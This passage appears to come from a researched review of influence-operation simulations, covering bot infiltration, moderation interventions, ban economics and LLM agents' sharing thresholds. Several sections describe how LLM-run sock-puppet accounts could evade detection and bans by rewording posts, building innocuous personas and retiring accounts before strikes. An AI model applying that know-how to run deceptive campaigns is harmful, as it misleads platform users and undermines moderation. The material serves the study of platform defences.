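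The ranking of tactics depends partly on the ranges tested. Going from 1% to 10% infiltration means persuading the average user to follow 45 more operator accounts, which may be much harder than writing a more attractive post. The tactics are also independent in the model, but on a real platform an account with appealing posts will probably gain followers. An operator might therefore need appeal to achieve infiltration.

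Infiltration also enlarged the cascades of low-quality posts more than the other tactics did. About ten times as many accounts saw a message as reshared it, for both operator and genuine posts. Among mid-sized cascades, a tenfold increase in reshares multiplied the audience by about 6.3 for operator posts and 3.6 for genuine ones. A moderator who counts only reshares would therefore underestimate how much more the audience grows for an operator's post than for a genuine one.

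### Accounts with many followers

Truong and colleagues report that a network with hubs is more vulnerable to operators, even though operators do less harm when they target hubs.

For the first result, they rewired the network in ways that kept or destroyed its hubs and clusters. Hubs significantly lowered relative quality, while clusters made no significant difference. For the second, they made users with many followers more likely to follow the operator accounts, but kept the average number of followers per operator account the same. Relative quality was significantly higher than when the followers were random. Targeting users on one political side, or those who already shared a lot of misinformation, also reduced the harm.

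Crowding explains both results. In this network, accounts with many followers also tend to follow many others, so the hubs' feeds receive many genuine posts, which quickly displace one another. Operator posts spread evenly across the network avoid this competition. When the operator targets hubs, its own posts displace one another, and most other users see few of them. A hub's feed holds only 15 posts, so once junk fills it, more junk cannot lower its quality further.

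This fits the earlier comparison of ways to place ten accounts, in which spreading them out worked best under simple contagion. SimSoM also assumes simple contagion, and complex contagion could favour concentration. Truong and colleagues tested targeting at 10% infiltration because the differences were significant only when infiltration was high. They say attackers with limited resources still need study, and careful targeting would matter most for those attackers.

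### What changed from the draft

Versions of this study have circulated under three titles since 2019, and their numbers are not interchangeable. The abstract of the first, *Information Pollution by Social Bots* (2019), already reported that targeting random users did more damage than targeting hubs. A later draft, *Manipulating the Online Marketplace of Ideas* (Lou, Flammini and Menczer, 2019), added that quality falls abruptly once infiltration reaches about 1%. The published article does not report any such threshold. Several differences between the models could explain this.

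| | Draft | Published version |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine users | 10,000 in an artificial network | 10,006 from Twitter |
| Genuine accounts each user follows | 3 | About 180 |
| Operator accounts | About 1,000 | About 500 |
| Operator accounts a user follows at 1% infiltration | About 10 | About 5 |
| Operators' share of the accounts a user follows | 77% | 3% |
| Genuine posts | Appeal equals quality, and good posts are rare | Appeal is independent of quality, and most posts are good |
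| What makes a user pick a post | Appeal | Appeal, number of shares and recency |

The fifth row matters most. In the draft, a user at 1% infiltration follows three people and ten bots, so bots make up about 77% of the accounts they follow, and the collapse in quality is unsurprising. In the published model, the operator accounts would make up only about 74% even if every user followed all 500 of them.

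Lou and colleagues also describe the critical level as bots persuading "as little as 1% of the humans" to follow them. This figure applies to each bot separately. With 1,000 bots choosing followers at random, practically every user follows at least one, so the figure does not mean that a campaign can ruin a platform by reaching only 1% of its users.

The versions differ less on hubs than their abstracts suggest. In the draft, targeting hubs did slightly more harm than random targeting when infiltration was low, and less harm above 1%. The published article confirms the second finding on a real network. Its claim that hubs make a network more vulnerable comes from the new rewiring experiment and concerns the shape of the network rather than the operator's choice of targets. The 2023 preprint's abstract used "influential accounts" where the published one uses "hub accounts", which made the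 two findings easier to confuse.

### Comparison with observed sharing

Lou and colleagues compared the draft model with two patterns in real data. The first is that true and false news can be equally popular. On Facebook, the distribution of shares was nearly the same for articles supporting true and false claims, and Twitter data on low-credibility and fact-checking sources looked similar. The group had published an earlier paper exploring whether information overload and short attention spans could explain the Facebook pattern without bots, but they retracted it after finding an error in the analysis. In the draft, Lou and colleagues report that the model cannot produce equal popularity without bots but can with a few that are only mildly deceptive. With more infiltration or deception, low-quality posts become more popular than good ones, as other researchers had found for debunked news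 on Twitter.

This is fairly weak support. If a model can produce equal or unequal popularity depending on its settings, neither pattern is a strong test of it. The simple model's failure without bots shows that it lacks something, but the missing element could be a feature of human users rather than bots, such as a preference for stories that suit their politics.

The second pattern is amplification, in which the number of human tweets linking to a low-credibility article on Twitter rises more than proportionally with the number of bot tweets. The draft model shows the same relationship, but Lou and colleagues demonstrated it at an infiltration of 50%, where a user in the standard network follows three people and about 500 bots.

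Truong and colleagues based more of the published model on data, including the feed size, the quality of posts and the balance between new posts and reshares. They chose the distribution of appeal so that a few messages go viral and most do not, as on Twitter, so the model's match with Twitter on this point does not independently test it. Nobody has checked the results about infiltration and targeting against a real campaign.

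### Bots that silence the other side

An older model, from Ross and colleagues' *Are social bots a real threat?* (2019), builds on the spiral of silence, the political scientist Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann's 1974 theory about what people are willing to say in public. As Cabrera, Ross and colleagues explain in *The influence of community structure on opinion expression* (2021), people fear isolation and speak up less when those around them seem to disagree. Their private opinions do not change, so one side can come to dominate public discussion even if most people disagree with it.

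Suppose a user supports a policy and has five contacts who talk about it, three in favour and two against. Two operator accounts join the conversation and oppose the policy. The user now hears from four opponents and three supporters, and falls silent. Each of the user's contacts then hears from one fewer supporter, which may silence some of them too.

*How social bots tip the scales in public debate on social media* (The Star, 2019) describes a simulated network of 1,000 users whose opinions were evenly split. Without bots, the most central user's opinion became the consensus 60–70% of the time. Bots making up 2–4% of the network could be enough to tip the climate of opinion their way in two out of three cases, depending on their position and how densely connected the network was.

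That effect is smaller than it sounds, because either side of an evenly divided network should win about half of the time without bots. The bots therefore raised their side's chances from roughly one half to two thirds. They would probably achieve less where one side already had a clear majority.

Cabrera and colleagues later put the same simulated users into networks made up of separate communities. One opinion was less likely to disappear from the whole network when it had many small communities, and more likely to disappear when the communities had many links between them. They did not add bots, but their results suggest that a bot operator would have to win over each community of a fragmented network separately.

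### Why a weak bot can persuade more people

Researchers have found that real bots tend to have few human contacts, yet their posts can spread widely. To explain this, Keijzer and Mäs (2021) suggest in *The strength of weak bots* that having few contacts may be an advantage.

They adapted a model of cultural change by the political scientist Robert Axelrod. Each of 144 users holds three beliefs and has 12 contacts. When one user sends another a belief on which they differ, the recipient adopts it with a probability equal to the fraction of beliefs they already share. One bot, whose beliefs never change, joins the network. At the start, nobody else holds the first of its beliefs.

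Suppose a user shares the second belief with the bot, and the first and third with a friend. The user then adopts the bot's first belief. The user and the friend still agree on the third, so the friend has a one in three chance of accepting the new belief when the user passes it on. But if the bot also converts the user on the third belief, the user and the friend share no beliefs, and the user can no longer persuade the friend. A bot that changes too many of a user's beliefs therefore cuts that user off from the people they might have influenced.

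Keijzer and Mäs varied the share of users linked to the bot and the bot's share of all messages, each from 5% to 95%. They ran every combination 25 times, continuing each run until no further change was possible. Their fitted regression implies that the bot's unique belief reached about 94% of users when both shares were 5%, and about 56% when both were 95%. When the bot sent 15% of messages, giving it more links raised adoption among its direct contacts from 5% to 73% but lowered adoption among everyone else from 79% to 4%. These figures appear to be shares of the whole population, in which case total adoption fell only from 84% to 77%.

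The effect persisted under several changes to the network, including one-way links and messages that went to all of a user's contacts at once. The bot's choice of contacts made surprisingly little difference. A bot linked to the least connected half of users did as well as one linked to the best connected half. A bot linked to only a twelfth of users did slightly better with the least connected ones, and in that case being more active helped it.

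A "weak" bot that sends 5% of all messages in a network of 144 users is still more than seven times as active as the average user. The simulations also have no time limit, and Keijzer and Mäs acknowledge that weak bots may take longer to persuade users. An operator trying to influence an election in two weeks could do better with a more active bot. Keijzer and Mäs describe the effect as "a largely untested hypothesis" about real platforms.

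### Conflicting advice

The three studies suggest contradictory strategies for a bot operator. SimSoM's results favour winning as many followers as possible across the whole network and posting heavily, while Keijzer and Mäs's results favour having a few contacts and posting infrequently. Ross and colleagues found that central users usually determine the consensus, which makes central positions attractive to an operator, but targeting hubs backfires in SimSoM at high infiltration.

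Much of the disagreement arises because the researchers measured different things. In SimSoM, every additional follower gives a bot another feed to fill with junk, and users never become too different to influence one another. This model fits an operator who wants to bury accurate reporting during a crisis. Keijzer and Mäs's model fits one who wants people to adopt a belief and pass it on, and Ross and colleagues' model fits one who wants a position to look more popular than it is.

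The conflict also affects defences. Truong and colleagues suggest challenging accounts that post at very high rates to prove they are human, which would limit flooding. But in Keijzer and Mäs's model, slowing down a hyperactive bot could eventually make it more persuasive. Truong and colleagues also want platforms to detect and remove more deceptive accounts. But Keijzer and Mäs warn that the most effective bots may be the quiet ones, which give detectors less data. A platform that measured success by the number of accounts removed could miss them.

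None of the three studies simulated a platform that took action against the bots. Truong and colleagues inferred their countermeasures from the effects of the parameters. Their model allows a rough estimate of the effect of bans, because adding operator accounts has the same effect on quality as increasing infiltration (γ). Banning half of the operator's accounts at random would therefore be equivalent to halving γ, provided the operator did not replace them.

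### What language models would change

SimSoM has no parameter for the cost of an account, but cost affects how many accounts an operator can run. In the model, harm depends on how many operator accounts each user follows. A thousand accounts at 1% infiltration do about as much harm as 500 at 2%, since the average user follows ten either way. Cheap accounts therefore help an operator only if they attract followers.

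An LLM might also raise infiltration by maintaining a believable persona for months and replying to the users it is meant to attract as followers. SimSoM cannot predict by how much, because the researcher sets the infiltration parameter γ in advance. The assumption that followers are random is also doubtful. In the Russian Twitter operation that Schroeder and colleagues describe, a few users saw most of the content, which is closer to the concentrated targeting that did less harm in SimSoM. LLM-run accounts would be more dangerous in this model if they could reach ordinary users beyond those few.

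In SimSoM, better writing corresponds to higher appeal, which seems to help bots only a little when infiltration is low. But the model gives each message the same appeal for every user, whereas an LLM can write a different version for each community. Personalised posts might therefore achieve more than the results for φ suggest.

Agents in SimSoM can post or reshare but cannot reply to or befriend anyone. The operator accounts never read what genuine users write, so they cannot adapt to it, and users cannot unfollow them during a run. Truong and colleagues defend the fixed network by arguing that people are slow to unfollow accounts. They also say that feeds increasingly show posts from accounts the user does not follow, which could let an operator reach people without winning followers.

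Adaptation could also weaken Keijzer and Mäs's result. Their bot isolates its converts because it pushes all of its beliefs and never changes them. An LLM-run account could agree with a community about everything except the one claim it wants to plant. In the example above, the user would adopt the first belief, keep the third and remain able to persuade the friend. Such an account could have many contacts and post often without causing the isolation that made strong bots less effective in the simulations.

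## Simulated moderation of misinformation from the 2020 US election

The bot simulations above used invented posts and had no moderator. *Combining interventions to reduce the spread of viral misinformation* (Bak-Coleman, Kennedy and colleagues, 2022) started from false stories that had spread on Twitter and estimated how much less they would have spread if the platform had intervened.

During the 2020 US election, dozens of analysts logged false or misleading claims as they appeared, including the rumour that marking a ballot with a Sharpie pen made it invalid. The log contained 430 stories. The researchers wrote search terms for each story, pulled matching posts from a collection of 1.04 billion election tweets, and looked for events, periods when posting about a story rose quickly and then died down. This gave them 454 events and about 10.5 million posts. Posts include tweets, retweets,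 quote tweets and replies, so a reply that debunks a story presumably adds to its total.

### A model fitted to each event

The model tracks the number of posts about a story in five-minute steps. It represents each account only by its follower count and does not include who follows whom. Bak-Coleman and colleagues left out the follower network because Twitter's ranking algorithm decides which posts people see, and outsiders do not know how it works. They adapted the model from work on superspreaders of disease, and it treats sharing as a simple contagion.

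The expected number of posts y depends on a hidden quantity v, called virality, which stands for how visible the story is at that moment:

E[yₜ] = exp(α + β vₜ₋₁)

vₜ = δ e^(−λt) vₜ₋₁ + log(followers of the accounts that posted in step t − 1)

The parameter α sets the background rate of posting, and β sets how strongly visibility produces new posts. The parameters δ and λ make visibility fade at a rate that increases as the event ages. Each post raises the story's visibility in proportion to the logarithm of the post's audience, and greater visibility leads to more posts.

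The researchers fitted these parameters to each event separately. They simulated every event 500 times, starting from its first five minutes, and gave each simulated post the follower count of an account that had posted at that stage of the real event. Without intervention, the simulations produced a total of 10.8 million posts (interval 9.8 to 11.7 million), compared with the 10.4 million observed.

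That is a reasonable check, but the parameters came from the same events that the simulations then reproduced, which is easier than predicting a new event. It also doesn't test how people would respond to a ban or a prompt, which the researchers had to assume. The model did not suit every story either, because a claim that is on the television news every night can spread without followers sharing it. The researchers dropped 90 of 544 candidate events, including those about the voting-machine company Dominion, which involved long periods of heavy discussion.

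The table gives the main results with 89% credible intervals. Under the model, each interval has an 89% probability of containing the true value.

| Simulated intervention | Reduction in posts | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Remove every matching post after 30 minutes | 93.8% | 92.9–94.4% |
| Remove every matching post after four hours | 55.6% | 50.7–59.2% |
| Cut virality by 10% after four hours | 45.3% | 39.4–49.8% |
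| Prompt that cuts sharing by 5% | 15.2% | 3.0–24.3% |
| Prompt that cuts sharing by 10% | 26.4% | 18.1–33.5% |
| Prompt that cuts sharing by 20% | 40.3% | 34.0–45.1% |
| Prompt that cuts sharing by 40% | 55.6% | 50.9–59.0% |
| Three-strikes bans for verified accounts | 12.7% | 2.3–23.0% |
| Modest combination | 53.3% | 48.2–58.2% |
| Stronger combination | 63.0% | 58.4–66.9% |

### Delay and coverage

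To simulate removal, the researchers ran an event normally until a chosen moment and then set the number of new posts to zero. Waiting four hours instead of 30 minutes allows about another 40% of the total posts, because so much of the posting happens early.

In the third row, a 10% cut in virality after four hours has about four fifths of the effect of complete removal at the same point. Bak-Coleman and colleagues call this measure a virality circuit breaker, and a platform might implement it by no longer recommending posts on the topic. The expected number of posts depends exponentially on virality, so a 10% cut in virality can reduce posts by much more than 10%. If βv is 5, for example, lowering it to 4.5 reduces the expected number of posts in the next step by 39%, and having fewer posts then makes the story even less visible. The result is good evidence that a partial reduction in virality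 can achieve most of the effect of removal, but it gives little indication of how much a platform would have to intervene, because nobody has established what change to a real feed would lower v by 10%.

The effect of both measures depends on how many stories the platform acts on. If it can identify and check only a random fifth of stories, removal after 30 minutes would eliminate only about 19% of all posts (a fifth of 93.8%), and removal after four hours about 11%. A prompt that cuts everyone's sharing by 10% does better than either. Removal could eliminate more posts if the platform chose the stories that will grow largest, since the events differ in size by several orders of magnitude. But it would have to choose within minutes, and Watts's simulations give reason to doubt that large cascades look different from small ones at the start.

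A version of SimSoM with a moderator gives a second estimate of the effect of delay, using a graph. Truong, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure*, gave each illegal post a constant chance of removal per time step and compared the results with a matched baseline without removal. When the average post stayed up for less than nine hours, removal cut illegal content by 95–100% on every measure. When the average was one day, the number of users who saw any illegal content fell by only about 60%. When it was more than 46 days, removal made practically no difference.

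These deadlines are much longer than those from the election data, in which four hours was already late. The election stories entered the dataset because they grew fast, whereas the illegal posts in SimSoM are no more appealing than other posts. A deadline that works for routine illegal content could easily be too late for a rumour on election night.

Real platforms remove posts more slowly than they should according to either simulation. The takedown audit used a year of records that platforms must file under the EU's Digital Services Act to estimate the average delay between posting and removal. It was 6 days on TikTok, 31 on Facebook, 87 on Instagram, 136 on Snapchat and 286 on YouTube, though copyright claims dominate the YouTube figure. Platforms usually respond within a day once somebody reports a post. Most of the delay therefore seems to come before anyone reports the post, and a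 legal deadline that starts with the report would not shorten that part.

Fact-checks also arrive late. *Collaboratively adding context to social media posts reduces the sharing of false news* (2024) estimates that a Community Note, a correction written and rated by Twitter users, roughly halves further retweets of the post it appears on. But the average note appeared after 15 hours, when a tweet already had almost 80% of its reach, and total retweets fell by only about 16%.

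### Why small changes in sharing add up

In the simulations, a prompt that makes people 10% less likely to share removes 26% of posts, because each share it prevents also prevents the later shares that would have followed.

A simpler calculation than the fitted model approximates the size of the effect. Suppose each post leads to R further posts on average, where R is less than 1. One initial post then produces a total of 1 + R + R² + …, or 1/(1 − R), posts, including itself. If R is 0.77, the total is about 4.3. A prompt that cuts sharing by 20% lowers R to about 0.62 and the total to 2.6, a 40% reduction. With R starting at 0.77, the calculation gives reductions of 14%, 25%, 40% and 57% for the four prompts in the table, all within two percentage points of the simulated results.

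The effect compounds little when R is low. If R is 0.3, most posts are first posts, so the same 20% cut in resharing removes only 8% of all posts.

Tokita, Aslett and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring receptivity to misinformation at scale on a social media platform*, reached a much less hopeful result with 37 popular news articles that fact-checkers had rated false or misleading. They surveyed Americans about each article within 48 hours of publication to estimate how many of the Twitter users exposed to it were likely to believe it. They then simulated adding steps to retweeting that made people 75% less likely to retweet. Exposure among likely believers fell by at most 16.5%, even when the steps were in place from the start.

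One of the two studies counts posts, while Tokita and colleagues estimate how many people are exposed to them. If an account with a million followers posts a false article and a prompt stops every retweet, the number of posts may fall from thousands to one, yet a million people can still see it. Accounts with large followings were often among the first to share the articles in Tokita and colleagues' sample. Showing the posts to fewer people worked better because it also affected the original tweets. A 75% cut in visibility reduced exposure among likely believers by up to 68%, but by 25% or less when it was delayed by more than ten hours. Tokita and colleagues assumed that every follower of a sharer eventually sees the article, so their exposure figures are upper bounds. These figures are still a better guide than a count of posts for a platform that cares about how many people see a false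 story.

### Bans and combinations

Bak-Coleman and colleagues simulated bans in two ways. They first removed 1,504 accounts that had posts in their dataset and had disappeared from Twitter by late January 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol. The paper reports that this reduced posts by 30%, with an interval of 10.2% to 22.7%. The estimate lies outside the interval, so at least one of these numbers must be wrong. The paper also describes the effect as comparable to a 10% prompt, which removed 26.4% of posts, but this does not show which number is wrong. The safest reading is that the bans removed between a tenth and a third of posts.

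Findings on the real bans are also mixed. Scimex's *Mass Twitter bans after January 6 riots reduced misinformation* describes a study which found that people who had followed the banned accounts tended to retweet less misinformation. The Institute for Data, Democracy, and Politics' *Explaining Twitter's inability to effectively moderate content during the COVID-19 pandemic* summarises research which found that virality rose among the targeted accounts and politically similar ones.

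The second simulated policy bans an account after it has taken part in three separate false stories. Sharing or quoting another account's post counts as taking part, since otherwise large accounts could amplify disposable small ones without risking a ban. Applying the rule only to verified accounts removed 12.7% of posts. When the researchers instead applied it to accounts above a follower threshold, it had a pronounced effect only if the threshold was as low as about 10,000, which would require banning tens of thousands of people.

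Each measure works well only at a strength that seems impractical, so the researchers also tried weak versions of all of them together. In the modest combination,

- a circuit breaker cuts virality by 10% after two hours, for 5% of stories,
- the platform removes a fifth of those stories altogether after four hours,
- a prompt reduces everyone's sharing by 10%, and
- past bans stay in force, with a three-strikes rule for verified accounts and those with more than 100,000 followers.

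Together these remove 53.3% of posts. The stronger combination removes 63.0%. It doubles the coverage and strength of the circuit breaker, halves the response times, uses a 20% prompt and lowers the follower limit to 50,000.

Most of this reduction must come from the prompt and the bans. In the modest version, the circuit breaker and removal affect only one story in 20, so even erasing those stories would remove only about 5% of posts on average. The prompt alone accounts for 26%, so the bans must account for most of the rest.

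The researchers acknowledge that no experiment has confirmed their results. An experiment would have required Twitter to apply the measures to millions of people. Twitter may already have been using some of them in 2020, in which case the simulations show the benefit of doing more. The model also covers only periods of rapid spread. About a quarter of the posts on a story came after its largest event, and the researchers estimated the effect of moderation on these posts from the tendency of larger events to be followed by more discussion. They had to assume that moderation would not change that tendency.

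### Friction and learning on a simulated network

A real prompt affects true stories as well as false ones, because the platform often does not know which stories are false. Jahn, Rendsvig and colleagues (2023) examined this problem with a modified SimSoM in *Friction Interventions to Curb the Spread of Misinformation on Social Media*. They use "friction" to mean any design that makes sharing take more effort, such as a pop-up question or a short quiz.

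Their network has 1,000 agents, with hubs and clusters like those on Twitter. When an agent tries to reshare a post, a prompt stops it with probability f, either because the agent reconsiders or because it fails the quiz. An agent that has seen a prompt may also learn from it and, with probability ℓ, choose later posts to reshare by quality instead of by how engaging they are. The researchers ran 813 combinations of f and ℓ, 50 times each.

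Friction without learning reduced the number of reshares but left the average quality of posts unchanged, because the prompt stopped good and bad posts alike. With learning, a small amount of friction raised average quality. At f = 0.1, which blocks only 5% of all actions because half of them are new posts, average quality rose to about 0.41 if agents applied what they had learned half of the time. If they always applied it, quality rose to 0.47, more than a third higher than without learning. More friction did not raise quality further, and a lot of friction lowered it again, because agents who were blocked from sharing could not apply what they had learned. The highest correlation between a post's quality and its popularity was only 0.139.

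The low dose works partly because the simulation runs until quality settles, which gives nearly every agent time to learn. An agent that acts 60 times at f = 0.1 has about a 95% chance of having seen at least one prompt. A higher f mostly makes agents learn sooner, while blocking more shares. On a real platform, people might forget the lesson or learn to click through the pop-up.

The more serious gap is that the researchers chose the values of ℓ, so the simulation shows how much learning would help but not whether a quiz teaches anything. The journal version, Jahn, Rendsvig and colleagues' *A perspective on friction interventions to curb the spread of misinformation* (2025), proposes a field experiment to test whether it does, and the University of Copenhagen's *Small digital frictions can slow the spread of misinformation* (2025) describes that experiment as the next step.

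Until then, some doubt is warranted. *The case against efficiency* (Garland, Bak-Coleman and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence on friction and concludes that measures aimed at individual judgement tend to work less reliably at scale than limits built into the platform, such as WhatsApp's cap on forwarding. Bak-Coleman also co-wrote the 2022 simulation paper, and the review is noticeably less favourable to prompts than those simulations were.

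### Prompts when operators do not hesitate

All of these results describe a platform whose users are mostly people. A prompt to reconsider works by giving a person a moment of doubt. An operator account run by an LLM has instructions to spread the story, and its software can dismiss the prompt or reword the post to avoid it. Jahn and colleagues hoped that friction would burden inauthentic accounts, but a multiple-choice quiz about community standards is easy for a current model. Some genuine users would fail the quiz or give up, so the measure could increase the operators' share of the remaining activity.

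In an example with invented numbers, a story has 1,000 posts, and a prompt cuts human sharing by 20% while operator posts stay the same. In the simple case, human posts fall by 20% and nothing else changes. In the chain case, operators write all the first posts and people only pass them on, so each lost share also removes the later shares it would have caused.

| Operator posts before the prompt | Total afterwards, simple case | Total afterwards, chain case |
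|---|---|---|
| 100 of 1,000 | 820 (18% fewer) | 357 (64% fewer) |
| 500 of 1,000 | 900 (10% fewer) | 833 (17% fewer) |

The first column of results reduces human posts by 20%, so 900 become 720 and 500 become 400. In the chain case, 100 operator posts that grow to 1,000 imply an R of 0.9. The prompt lowers R to 0.72, which gives a total of 100/(1 − 0.72), or about 357 posts. With 500 operator posts, R is only 0.5, so each post leads to fewer others and the prompt prevents far fewer posts.

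A prompt is therefore still useful against a campaign that relies on people to do most of the spreading, but it does little when the operators produce half of the posts themselves. Operators can also respond by posting more. To get back to 1,000 posts in the chain case, the smaller campaign would need 280 operator posts instead of 100, and the larger one 600 instead of 500. An LLM can write the extra posts in minutes, but they may not increase the campaign's influence, because operator posts that nobody passes on raise the count without necessarily reaching anyone.

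### Bans when accounts are cheap

In the election simulations, a banned account never returns or is replaced. This is a fair approximation for well-known people with large followings, who could not easily start again, but a poor one for someone running many fake accounts. According to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025), the text-message verification needed to open a fake account cost an average of $0.10 on X and $0.08 on Meta. At the X price, an operator could verify replacements for all 1,504 accounts in the simulated ban for about $150. But some purchases fail, and the researchers' attempts to verify fake US Facebook accounts succeeded 21% of the time with one large provider and more than 90% of the time with another.

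If an operator opens r accounts a day and the platform bans a fraction b of the operator's accounts each day, the number of surviving accounts settles at about r/b. With 50 new accounts a day and a daily ban rate of 10%, the operator keeps about 500 accounts, the size of the bot network in SimSoM. This would cost roughly $5 a day on X.

An operator can buy a new account for ten cents, but it comes without an audience, and extra accounts do little harm in SimSoM without one. If an account needs 30 days to build a following, and the daily ban rate of 10% applies from the beginning, only about 4% of new accounts last that long. Bans can therefore work even when replacements are cheap, if the platform catches accounts while they are still growing. An LLM makes this harder because it can run hundreds of personas that spend their first month talking about football, which gives a detector nothing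 to act on. The three-strikes rule would not affect them during that month, and an operator could avoid it afterwards by retiring each persona after its second false story.

Audiences can also move between accounts. *Facebook's Architecture Undermines Vaccine Misinformation Removal Efforts* (Broniatowski, Gu and colleagues, 2022) found that when Facebook removed anti-vaccine pages, the administrators of the remaining pages directed people to new ones. A simulated ban should therefore include the rate at which banned accounts are replaced and the fraction of followers who move to the replacements. Governments can influence the price of an account. Verification cost an average of $4.93 in Japan and $3.24 in Australia, where SIM cards are expensive and buyers must show photo identification, compared with $0.26 in the United States.

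### Removal when the wording changes

Removal and circuit breakers depend on recognising posts about a story, not on users' consciences or the price of an account. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found their posts with search terms, which analysts updated as new phrases such as "sharpiegate" caught on. When people copy a hashtag or retweet, a short list of terms will find most of what they post. An operator with an LLM can word the story differently for every account, or write it in another language, and the same list could miss those posts.

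Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026), in *TeleTwin*, tested how well detectors find campaigns written by an LLM. They inserted the campaigns into 1.07 million messages collected from 195 public Telegram channels, so they knew exactly which messages belonged to a campaign. Detectors that look for identical text, shared links or simultaneous posting failed once the campaign's messages were reworded, spread out in time or stripped of links. A detector that compares meaning across languages found loud campaigns but missed quiet ones, and it falsely flagged some political perspectives more than others.

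A topic search can catch reworded posts that a search for copied text would miss, because a false story about Sharpies has to mention pens and ballots somewhere. But broader search terms also catch more innocent posts, which matters if a platform removes posts outright. A circuit breaker can tolerate more mistakes because a post included by mistake reaches fewer people but isn't removed. It would also slow operator posts and human posts equally, which a prompt cannot do.

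In the simulations, removal ends an event permanently. But if a platform removes an LLM-run campaign's posts after four hours, the operator can post a new version of the claim that the old search terms do not match. The platform then has to find the story again while it spreads for another four hours.

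## Measuring when a language model shares a post

The simulations described so far either assumed how users respond to one another or fitted that response to past events. There is little alternative with people, because a researcher cannot show one person the same post 200 times and count how often they share it, but this is easy to do with a language model. In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Fabian Baumann and Michele Starnini measured f(m, k), the probability that an LLM agent shares a post when m of its k contacts have shared it. They then tested whether they could use these measurements to predict cascades among 1,000 such agents.

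### Two million queries per post

The agents run on mistral:7b, a small model that anyone can download. Each query contains an instruction to act as a social media user who "tries to maximize engagement", the text of a post, and a line such as "supported by 2 out of 10 of the peers you follow". The model must answer YES or NO to whether it would reshare the post. It has no memory of earlier decisions and isn't told who shared the post.

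The four posts read "Migration must be limited", "Migration must be stopped", "The police should be defunded" and "Everybody should have the right to own a gun". Baumann and Starnini queried the model 200 times for every combination of m and k, covering 147 values of k between 1 and 155. This took about two million queries per post. If five queries in a row produced no position, they drew the answer at random. These random answers would move the results towards even odds for combinations that often produced refusals.

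### How many contacts it takes

Under Watts's rule, two sharers among ten contacts have the same effect as 20 among 100. But a mistral:7b agent shares with probability at most 0.01 when two of its ten contacts share, and between 0.20 and 0.94, depending on the post, when 20 of 100 do.

The table shows how many contacts must have shared a post before an agent has a 50% chance of sharing it at a single exposure. The ranges cover the four posts. The last column shows what a fixed-fraction rule would predict if it were correct for agents with 20 contacts.

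| Contacts | Fraction needed for even odds | Contacts needed | Fixed-fraction prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.28–0.34 | 6–7 | 6–7 |
| 50 | 0.18–0.29 | 9–15 | 14–17 |
| 152 | 0.08–0.12 | 12–18 | 43–52 |

From the first row to the last, the number of contacts rises 7.6 times, but the number of sharers needed only doubles or triples, so a rule based on the fraction of contacts who share fails. A rule based only on the number of sharers, like Centola and Macy's, also fails, because it would predict six or seven sharers in every row. The measured number grows roughly with the square root of the number of contacts, which is between what the two rules predict.

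In the earlier calculations with Watts's fixed-fraction rule, an operator needed many accounts to persuade a well-connected user. If such users responded like mistral:7b, the operator would need about a third as many. An operator who controlled 12 to 18 of the 152 accounts that an agent follows would have an even chance of persuading it at one exposure.

For agents with many contacts, the probability of sharing rises from almost zero to almost one as more of those contacts share, though it sometimes dips slightly along the way.

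### The effect of the wording

The probability of sharing varies most between posts when an agent has few contacts. The table gives the measured probability when one of an agent's two or three contacts has shared the post. It also gives the tipping seed, the fraction of agents that must share the post at the start for the cascade to reach half of the network. The tipping seeds are mean-field predictions based on the measured responses.

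| Post | One of two | One of three | Tipping seed, sparse network | Tipping seed, denser network | Tipping seed, network with hubs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Migration limited | 0.41 | 0.20 | 21.4% | 10.2% | 6.1% |
| Migration stopped | 0.04 | 0.02 | Above 30% | 21.1% | 13.3% |
| Defund the police | 0.69 | 0.23 | 18.7% | 13.5% | 9.9% |
| Gun rights | 1.00 | 0.82 | 1.6% | 5.8% | 4.4% |

The sparse and denser networks have random links, with an average of two contacts per agent in the sparse network and five in the denser one. The third network has an average of about six, but a few agents have far more.

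The two migration posts differ by a single word, but the one with "stopped" needs about twice as many seeds as the one with "limited" on the denser network. Four posts are too few to separate the effect of a word from the effect of the position it expresses. An operator with an LLM could try hundreds of wordings on simulated users and keep the best one, but this would help the campaign only to the extent that real users respond to the wordings as the simulated users do. Baumann and Starnini did not test whether rewording the gun-rights post would change the unusual response to it.

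The posts are more alike at higher degrees, as the narrow range of thresholds at 20 contacts shows. The probability of sharing still ranges from 0.20 to 0.94 across posts when 20 of 100 contacts have shared, because the response curves are so steep there that a small difference in threshold produces a large difference in probability.

### Repeated exposure

In the simulations, an agent that declines gets another chance whenever one more of its contacts shares. Predicting a cascade therefore requires the probability that an agent has shared by the time m contacts have. This is one minus the probability that it declined every time:

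F_eff(m, k) = 1 − ∏ (1 − f(m′, k)), with the product running from m′ = 1 to m.

In this example, an agent with three contacts can share the post about the police. The measured probability that it does so is 0.23 when one contact has shared the post. We use invented probabilities of 0.60 and 0.95 for when two and three contacts have shared it.

- After one contact shares, F_eff is 0.23.
- After the second, it is 1 − 0.77 × 0.40, or 0.69.
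- After the third, it is 1 − 0.77 × 0.40 × 0.05, or 0.98.

As in the independent cascade model, small probabilities add up over many exposures. Agents with many contacts get the most exposures, so they are even easier to persuade than the table of thresholds implies.

Baumann and Starnini show that this process is equivalent to giving each agent a random threshold at the start and letting it share once that many of its contacts have shared. Threshold theory can therefore still describe these agents, provided that thresholds vary from agent to agent and depend on degree. The assumption that one fixed fraction or number applies to every agent does not hold.

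The formula multiplies the probabilities because each query is independent of the ones before. But a person who has already refused to share a post twice probably dislikes it, and so is less likely to share it the third time. In an extreme case, 23% of people would share a post on first sight and the rest never would. Three exposures would persuade only 23% of them, whereas the formula, with a constant probability of 0.23, gives 54%. Assuming that human users decide afresh each time could therefore greatly exaggerate how much a campaign gains from repeating a post.

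### Predictions against full simulations

Baumann and Starnini put F_eff into Gleeson and Cahalane's mean-field equations and compared the results with full simulations, in which they queried the model anew for every decision. For most combinations of post and network, they ran 100 cascades at each of 12 seed fractions.

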